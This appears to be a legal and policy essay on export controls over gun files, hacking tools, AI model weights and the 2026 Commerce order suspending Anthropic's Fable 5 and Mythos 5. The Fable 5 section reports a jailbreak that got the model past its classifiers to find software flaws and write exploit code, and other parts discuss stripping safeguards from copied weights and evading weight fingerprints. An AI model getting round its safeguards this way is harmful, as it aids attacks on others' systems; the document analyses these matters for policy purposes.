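In 2020 the government moved most non-automatic guns, and the files for making them, from State Department to Commerce Department control. Commerce's export rules normally don't cover published software, so the move could have ended controls on gun files posted online. Commerce therefore made an exception that keeps a posted file controlled if it is ready to use in a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver. A group of states thought this too weak and challenged it, but in 2021 an appeals court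 held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision.

Bernstein could post his encryption program, Snuffle, today without a licence, but Defense Distributed can't freely post printer-ready files for its Liberator pistol to the world. A better explanation than readiness for use is that everyone who shops or banks online needs encryption, while few people need to print a pistol. Readiness doesn't fully explain the difference because turning source code into object code takes only a few keystrokes, as a scholar quoted in Nelson's dissent noted.

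### New Jersey's law

In November 2018, New Jersey went further than BIS. It criminalized distributing, to anyone in the state except licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun component. Judge Cheryl Krause, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), said the law applies to such a file "irrespective of any other uses it may have". The distributor's purpose doesn't matter either. The provision doesn't mention knowledge, but New Jersey's criminal code generally requires it for crimes whose definitions don't mention it.

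Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article for a gun-rights website, points out that a host could face charges if someone in New Jersey downloads a file, even if the host is in Florida or overseas. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence.

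Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. Krause rejected this in February 2026, holding that "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment. She cited the law professor Orin Kerr's example that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of a kick very well, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. Under the ruling, judges must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The company had listed its file formats without explaining what the files did or what ideas they expressed, and it had declined a chance to add those details. The court therefore upheld the dismissal of its case.

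Advocates on both sides have overstated the result. Edwards writes that the court found pure code unprotected because it is not expressive. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by the gun-control group Everytown Law, presents the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict these files. The court did not decide whether the files were speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were. Another distributor could still challenge the law with a more detailed complaint.

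In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By 2 December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

California is also testing how far state law reaches. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports that the state has sued two out-of-state publishers of gun files, and that a Florida designer and others have sued California in return. The plaintiffs suing California describe the designer's files as digital sculptures full of political satire, including a gun named to mock the governor of Pennsylvania, and say nobody can print the files without first running separate software and making many choices.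 Krause found details like these missing. But if a joke is enough to make a gun file protected speech, distributors will add one, so judges will have to ask whether the law restricts the joke or only the part used to make the gun.

These laws have not stopped the designs from improving. For Reason's *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), a journalist in Florida printed a pistol frame from about $6 worth of plastic. With an expert's help, he took little more than half an hour to assemble a working gun from the frame and metal parts bought online. The laws are aimed mainly at people other than adults with skilled teachers, and they may do more to deter a teenager who would have downloaded a file on impulse, though the article has no evidence about that.

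### Hacking tools

In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control tools for creating and operating *intrusion software*. This meant software designed to evade detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or alter data or make a program follow outside instructions. The main target was spyware sold to repressive governments. Security researchers objected that they write code with the same functions to prove that a flaw is real. When BIS proposed rules in 2015, researchers warned that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a software company in another country. In 2017 the members narrowed the control on software to tools for generating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software. They also exempted technology shared to get a vulnerability fixed or to respond to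 an attack. Because a spy and a researcher can use identical code, the members had to add a purpose test to a control they had defined by function.

### Publication cannot be undone

A government that wrongly licenses a shipment of chips can refuse the next one and may be able to recover the first, but it can't recall a file once a company has published it, as the State Department found with the Liberator. Wrongly refusing to allow publication is usually easier to reverse, because the author can publish later. This is the strongest argument for controlling a dangerous file before its first release, even if nobody can show that the person releasing it means harm.

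Taken alone, the argument would justify delaying almost anything, and delay does harm. Bernstein first asked about Snuffle in 1992 and was still in court seven years later. Fletcher found that cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of how officials would treat their later applications. A short, fixed deadline would keep most of the benefit of checking a file in advance while limiting this harm.

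After a file is released, controls on it mainly affect people who obey them. They can still reduce casual copying, because large websites will remove files that are illegal to host, which makes them harder to find. This may work slightly better for the weights of a very large model than for a pistol design, because the weights are harder to store and run. But controls won't stop a foreign government or a well-funded company, and either needs only one copy.

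### Do weights resemble source code?

No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The case that they aren't is fairly strong. A programmer can follow Snuffle's four pages line by line, but a model with 70 billion weights, printed at a thousand numbers to the page, would fill 70 million pages, and no reader could work out from them what the model would output. No person wrote the numbers either, so Fletcher's main reason for protecting source code, that people write it for other people to read, doesn't apply. Weights are closer to object code, and most people who download them want a working model, much as Nelson said most people want working encryption. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass, and the comparison fits weights at least as well.

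Researchers do learn from weights, though they study them with software instead of reading them. They trace how a model arrives at an answer and check whether it behaves as its developer claimed. Fletcher valued source code partly because colleagues could turn it into a working program and test it, and published weights allow similar testing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about software for unlocking DVDs, a federal appeals court in New York treated even object code as speech when one programmer passes it to another. But the court still upheld the ban on distributing the software, because the ban targeted what the code did.

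A law aimed at the text a model produces would raise a more familiar free speech problem. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large amounts of paper and ink, although neither is speech, because the tax singled out the press. A government that banned a model for writing political satire would probably lose in court on similar grounds. It would have a much better chance of defending a ban on a model that designs pathogens.

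Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, but the claim would be reasonable in some settings. Under Krause's approach, a scientist who posts weights so that others can check a finding about how the model works could probably show an expressive use, while a company that supplies the same file to run a customer-service line probably could not. Even if a legislature wrote a control that depended only on what the file is, judges would still have to ask who was sending it to whom, and why.

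Licensing makes an item-bound control on chips more tolerable, because an official can approve harmless buyers, but for speech, requiring permission in advance is the form of control that courts distrust most. The rules in *Bernstein* failed because they had no firm deadline and no route to court, and Congress still exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A licence requirement for publishing weights would be much safer from legal challenge if it included a firm deadline and judicial review. The government could also try to justify a prior restraint on grounds of national security, which it did not attempt in *Bernstein*, but the standard that Fletcher quoted requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Officials might be able to prove that about a model they had tested and found able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but they could hardly prove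 it about every model above some threshold of training computation.

These objections are much weaker if the developer keeps the weights secret. A company that sends an unpublished model to one foreign customer is making a sale, and requiring a licence for that sale doesn't stop anyone from publishing an idea. An employee who steals the file to sell it has an even weaker free-speech claim.

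## The 2025 US export control on model weights

The United States has only ever put unpublished model weights on its export control list. It did so in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule and added a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls these the first export controls on AI model weights. BIS never enforced the entry, but its drafters had to decide what counts as a set of weights, as will anyone who writes a similar control.

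### What the entry covered

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled exports of the weights of any unpublished model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need 90 days to perform that many operations.

Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would presume refusal unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 friendly places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Recipients from those places could generally use a licence exception, and could store the weights elsewhere if the site met BIS's security rules and was not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A German company could therefore keep a listed model in a data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company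 there needed a licence. BIS would presume refusal whether the Brazilian applicant was a hospital or a spyware firm.

The security rules appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a public archive of AI laws. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For a 140-gigabyte model, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 9 kilobytes a second. An honest company with careless security would break these rules, which makes sense if the main worry is theft.

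The entry also covered models that no Americans had helped train. BIS extended its foreign direct product rules to weights by treating a foreign data centre as a factory and its controlled chips as the machinery. If a Saudi company had trained a large private model on imported Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Indonesia. It would still have needed the licence if it had trained the model further on uncontrolled hardware.

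BIS deliberately left two large gaps. Export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from the favoured countries so that American laboratories could keep their foreign engineers. It also placed no new limits on using a model over the internet, so a Brazilian hospital that couldn't have the weights could still send questions to a model running in Virginia.

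### Why BIS controlled the file

BIS quoted a 2024 national security memorandum which warned that harm from AI "could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protection. BIS based its case for controlling weights on what a thief or a careless recipient could do with them, so the first recipient's good intentions didn't rule out harm.

BIS reasoned that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out, but producing new weights for a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips. A foreign government that obtains everything except the weights still has nothing useful. Someone who gets the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. When people use a model over the internet, the developer can refuse dangerous requests or close an account, but it can't do either to someone who has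 their own copy.

BIS justified the presumption of refusal on the grounds that a leak would be hard to reverse. A terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full abilities permanently and copy them to others. The argument is sound, but it also applies to weights held in allied countries and in the United States. BIS admitted that exports to a close ally carry some risk of theft, yet it exempted them. And because the EAR governs exports, a spy who sent the weights abroad would have broken the rule, but 4E091 didn't require an American laboratory to protect weights stored in the United States.

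### What BIS left out

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that "for now" their benefits outweighed the risks. Published weights let small companies build products such as translation tools and let outside researchers study a model's safety. The best published models were also weaker than the best private ones, and none was known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption also kept BIS away from the free-speech problems that defeated its encryption rules. However, it seems to undermine a control meant to prevent proliferation. A company that wanted to sell its private model to one bank in Kenya would probably have been refused a licence, but it could have posted the weights online for everyone, including the terrorist group. Few developers would give away such an expensive model just to avoid a licence.

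BIS also exempted private models weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would work out how many operations it took to train a model that matched the best published one on a range of common benchmarks. Any private model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

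This test doesn't quite do what BIS wanted, because developers differ in how efficiently they train. If the agencies decided that matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a laboratory with better methods might build a stronger model with 2 × 10²⁶ and be exempt. A less efficient laboratory that used 4 × 10²⁶ to train a weaker model would need a licence. BIS knew about such differences, since it cited private improvements in training methods as one reason unpublished models were ahead.

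The third exemption covered people who took a published model and trained it further in private. BIS's preamble allowed them up to 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations, or 25 percent of the number the agencies had worked out for the previous exemption, whichever was higher.

Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the agencies adopt that number. The allowance is then a quarter of it, 5 × 10²⁵, because that is more than 2 × 10²⁵. A drug company downloads the model and trains it on its own laboratory records with another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 2.15 × 10²⁶, which is over the basic threshold and too high for the exemption for weaker models. But the extra training is within the allowance, so the company can send its private version abroad without a licence under this entry. If it had added 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the private version would be on the list because the extra training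 would have exceeded the allowance.

The allowance is large. Even the drug company's smaller run would require nearly 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at the same 40 percent of peak speed. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that computation, and so might training it on papers about nerve agents. BIS considered only the amount of extra training, not its purpose.

### One model, many files

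Four common techniques turn a model's weights into a new file that keeps some or all of the old model's abilities.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, which may change every weight slightly. *Compression* stores the weights less precisely or deletes some of them. Storing each of 70 billion weights in four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the file from 140 gigabytes to 35, often with little loss of quality. *Merging* combines two models of the same design, for instance by averaging their weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher.

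BIS explicitly addressed the first two. It counted fine-tuning towards a model's total operations, and for foreign-made models it specified that the control still covered a fine-tuned or compressed version.

The operations behind a merged model are harder to count. A company might train a private model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and give copies to two teams, which each add 1.5 × 10²⁵. Each version then totals 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. Somebody could then merge the two versions by averaging their weights. If the shared starting point counts once, the merged model has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and is on the list. If it counts in each version's history, the total is 1.9 × 10²⁶. If only the averaging counts, the total is close to zero. BIS said that later training counts, but that doesn't settle the question, because averaging weights isn't training.

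Distillation probably falls outside the control. A company could put millions of questions to a controlled model over the internet and train a second model, the student, on the answers with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. BIS excluded the collection of training data from the count, which on a natural reading leaves out the computation used to generate the answers. The student contains none of the original model's weights, and the company never needs a copy of them. Developers can forbid distillation in their terms of use and watch for suspicious accounts, but a control on exporting weights doesn't help them stop it.

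A legislature could define a controlled model by the computing power used to train it, its performance in tests, or a digital fingerprint of its file. The table shows how well each definition would continue to cover a model that was initially controlled.

| Change to the model | Training computation | Tested capability | Exact fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Still covered | Covered if it still passes the limit | Missed |
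| Compression | Still covered | Covered unless quality drops too far | Missed |
| Merging | Depends on how operations are counted | Covered if the result passes the limit | Missed |
| Distillation | Probably missed | Covered if the student is strong enough | Missed |

### Choosing a definition

Training computation is a very practical measure for developers because they set a budget of operations before they start, so they can tell whether they will need a licence before there is a model to test. Later holders have more difficulty because they can't see the number in the file.

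Computation is only a rough guide to danger. BIS itself warned, for example, that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help amateurs make weapons. Such specialised models tend to be much smaller than general chatbots. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the 4E091 threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly, as a cap on chips would. At the lowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, threefold a year, a developer could have matched a 10²⁶-operation model of January 2025 with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations by November 2026. BIS accepted that better measures might emerge and said it would consider them.

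Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly than counting the computing power used to train it, and it can identify a dangerous student model that took little computing power to train. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a virology test may pass when somebody gives it a search engine or finds a better way to phrase the questions. Weights that a company lawfully stores in Singapore could therefore become controlled from one day to the next, even though the weights themselves had not changed. Testing also takes time and expertise, and a government would have to decide whether to trust tests that the developer ran itself.

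A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. A cloud company can automatically check every upload against a list of fingerprints, with practically no risk of flagging the wrong model. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the altered copy no longer matches the list. A government that had the original could compare the weights directly, since those of a lightly fine-tuned copy stay close to the original's. A thief could then reorder the model's internal parts without changing its answers, and investigators would have to undo the reordering before comparing the weights.

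Controls can cover a model because of how much computation went into training it or because of what it can do, just as controls on derivatives of smallpox virus can depend on descent from the virus or resemblance to it. The two criteria are more useful together. A government could require capability tests for every model above some amount of computation, and for smaller ones trained on dangerous subjects, and then put only the models that did alarmingly well on the control list. Fingerprints would have a more limited use, helping websites and cloud companies find unaltered copies of a stolen model.

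### How long the control could have lasted

Because BIS exempted models weaker than the best published one, each listed model would have come off the list once a published model caught up. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, was about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with published weights, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

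If the gap stayed at six to eight months, a private model released in January would leave the list between July and September. The control would also have applied between the model's completion and its release.

Even a delay as short as six months would have had some value. BIS wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. Software companies can fix many security flaws in six months, though nobody could do much in that time to prepare hospitals for a new kind of biological attack. The delay would also have done little harm to honest foreign customers, who could have kept using the models over the internet.

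Removing the exemption would have kept the control formally in force for longer, but American companies would then have needed licences to export models worse than ones anybody could download from China. They would have lost sales without making anyone safer. BIS predicted that foreign models would make controls on any model behind the frontier ineffective.

The benchmarks are a weaker part of the design. When published models catch up with a private model overall, the private model might still be far better at virology. In July 2026 Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer had promised to publish the weights, beat the leading American models on a major coding leaderboard. A few more results like that in other everyday subjects could have taken a private model off the list while it remained uniquely good at something dangerous. A better test would have been whether a published model matched the private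 one in the abilities that worried the government.

All of these dates depend on when foreign developers publish their weights. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing, an American control of this kind would last much longer, and if they published sooner, it might hardly apply.

### The rule that BIS didn't enforce

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries.

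BIS couldn't repeal the rule with a press release, so 4E091 remained in the regulations. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new rule can't take effect until the agency sends it to Congress, which then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure.

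The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun the process of repeal and told the public how it would use its discretion. In its 12 May decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal wasn't final, so Congress had nothing to review yet. But it found that the instruction not to enforce was final, applied to everybody, and suspended licence requirements that companies would otherwise have had to meet. Commerce therefore should have sent the instruction to Congress. GAO also stated that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

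For eighteen months, then, the law required companies to have a licence to export a listed model, although officials had said they wouldn't demand one. Pillsbury says companies had to weigh the compliance risks themselves. BIS can impose a civil fine without proving knowledge, and the government usually has five years to seek one, so a later administration could in theory have pursued a company for an unlicensed export in 2025. The company would have had a strong argument that punishing it for relying on BIS's own announcement was unfair, but a cautious lawyer might still have advised it to wait.

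BIS tried to replace the rule early in 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. BIS had earlier said it meant to rescind "portions" of the 2025 framework, which left open whether it would keep the control on weights.

The chip rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, as The Vanguard USA reported, and 4E091, the entry covering model weights, came off the control list on 19 November. But unpublished weights still count as items under the EAR, so end-use controls and notice letters can apply to them.

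## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a notice letter to stop foreigners from using the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although users never received a copy of the weights. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that developed the models, couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

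### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including *classifiers* (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking).

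Researchers at Amazon soon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials had asked the company, without giving details, to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

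At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, he required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The term covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so Anthropic also needed a licence to give its own engineers in that group access to the models. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic disabled both models that night.

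Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place until a third letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

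Accounts differ on whether Lutnick ever fully lifted the order on Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) describes a partial reversal, and Anthropic's announcement on 30 June still referred to access for a set of approved American organisations. But *The New York Times* saw the third letter and reported that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export or transfer either model, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*. Lutnick therefore lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 partly on 26 June and completely on 30 June. Most people still couldn't use the model afterwards because Anthropic had never offered it to the public, and the company was still working out with the government which partners to add.

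In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the order if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### A rule about military intelligence, applied to everyone

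Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

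Section 744.22 depends on who will use an item and what for, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, so a Canadian civilian needed the same licence as a hacker in the Chinese army. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public evidence about the models' abilities supports a concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

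The government could defend the order by pointing to the word "diversion". A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Canada, so any foreign account carries some risk. But the officer could also use one in Delaware, and the order did not restrict American companies. The diversion argument would also let BIS turn a control on military-intelligence users into a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful product.

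Section 4817 fits a worldwide order better because it concerns the technology itself. However, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that section's interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because notice letters don't follow the same process as licence applications. He was describing how BIS normally issues such letters, which doesn't settle whether section 4817 requires more.

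### What Anthropic no longer had to know

Without a notice, section 744.22 applies only if the exporter knows that an item is meant for a military-intelligence use or user. A company with millions of customers can honestly say it doesn't know what most of them are doing. Once Anthropic had the letter, it needed a licence for every foreign user, whatever it knew or believed about their plans. It also couldn't claim ignorance of the requirement, because Lutnick had addressed the letter to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the company had knowingly kept serving foreign customers, prosecutors would have had strong evidence that it acted wilfully.

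Anthropic could still have made an honest mistake about whether a user was foreign. It might, for example, have blocked every account with a foreign address but let in a French student living in Boston. That mistake would have been a defence to a criminal charge but not to a civil fine. If 1,000 such people had got through and BIS had treated each as a separate violation, the maximum fine would have been about $374 million.

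The legal risk was real, so shutting down completely was the cautious choice. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that it may also have served a political purpose, since a worldwide shutdown drew far more attention to the order than a partial one would have.

### Using a model and having a copy

The order assumed that Anthropic exports something when a customer abroad asks Fable 5 a question. But that customer only sends and receives text, so Anthropic keeps the control it would lose by handing over the weights. It can also investigate jailbreaks, because it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days.

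BIS had long treated remote use differently from handing over a copy. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them widely. BIS's dormant entry for model weights, 4E091, also didn't restrict use of a model over the internet.

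To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the *deemed exports* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither, because the user never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

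The government's best reply is distillation. If a rival can train a good copy of a model from enough of its answers, those answers gradually transfer the technology, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. This comparison helps with the French student in Boston, but less with customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. However, foreign customers of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not a working program as they would with object code.

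A narrower theory would treat some of the models' answers as exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and those items might include tools for cyberattacks. On this theory, Anthropic could need a licence to give a foreign spy working instructions for such a tool, whether a person or a model wrote them. But the theory supports blocking only those answers. It would justify cutting off a customer who wants help with a tax form only if Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to block the controlled answers separately.

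In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of capability they are meant to control. The first point is correct, and it gave Commerce a reasonable claim to authority over foreign engineers who worked directly with the weights. But it doesn't show that customers receive the model when they ask it a question. Under the law in June, the government's authority over ordinary customers was weak. The government has since taken a similar view of remote access to chips in section 744.24, which is open to the same doubt.

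Access to a model is much easier to control than copies of its weights. Anthropic controlled access to the model and cut it off worldwide within hours, which counts against the objection from the R Street Institute, a think tank, that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people could have downloaded them before Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, and the company could not have cut off those copies.

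### Whether the danger was in the model or the company

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. Officials gave reporters other reasons. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI official, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

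Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if the government withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model.

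Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they show only that this jailbreak revealed little, not that a worse one was impossible. Administration officials told FOX Business that the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic denies. The way the dispute ended fits Anthropic's account somewhat better. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the government lifted the order. If officials had believed that Fable 5's safeguards had failed generally, blocking one technique would have done little to reassure them, although they also obtained the wider commitments on monitoring and cooperation.

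A control based on what a model can do should cover every model that can do the same thing. The four House members asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration earlier in the year over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people therefore suspected the government of singling the company out.

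That suspicion is hard to prove, and officials also put pressure on OpenAI. At the government's request, the company initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, without a public dispute over a notice letter. This suggests that a company's willingness to cooperate affected how officials treated its model. "Recklessness" is also a complaint about a developer, whereas a rule about dangerous models would apply equally to a cooperative developer whose model had the same abilities.

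Notice letters have a serious weakness as item-bound controls. A company can check a chip's performance against a published list before selling it, but no developer could have looked up whether its model was like Fable 5 in the way that mattered. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a temporary category on the control list. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

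At the July hearing, Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that voluntary process, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. HSF Kramer point out that the executive order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement. After Kessler's testimony, though, a developer could reasonably regard the review as compulsory in practice. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

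### A lawsuit that ran out of time

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects. This argument was weaker because Lutnick hadn't relied on that law.

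Lutnick lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful. Judges usually dismiss a case once the plaintiff has what it asked for, although Legion could argue that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the order. Legion would then have to show that the government had plainly defied the statute, which FedEx failed to show, and a departure from BIS's old advice might not be enough. A company that loses access for three weeks therefore has little chance of a ruling in time to help, even if it has the better reading of the law.

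### The cost of not knowing who the users are

The shutdown most obviously harmed people the order did not cover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that they might lose service even if all their staff were American. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", who use them to find flaws before attackers do. Until 26 June, the order also kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the models. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

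The less a developer can find out about its users, the more harmless people it has to cut off to stop a few hostile ones. Suppose a model has 60,000 American users and 40,000 foreign ones, and ten of the foreigners work for a hostile intelligence service. If the developer could identify those ten, it could cut off only them. If it could check only nationality, it would also have to cut off 39,990 harmless foreigners. If it couldn't check even that, it would have to cut off all 100,000 users, 99,990 of them harmless. The ten spies lose access in every case, though they may lose little if another company's model is nearly as good.

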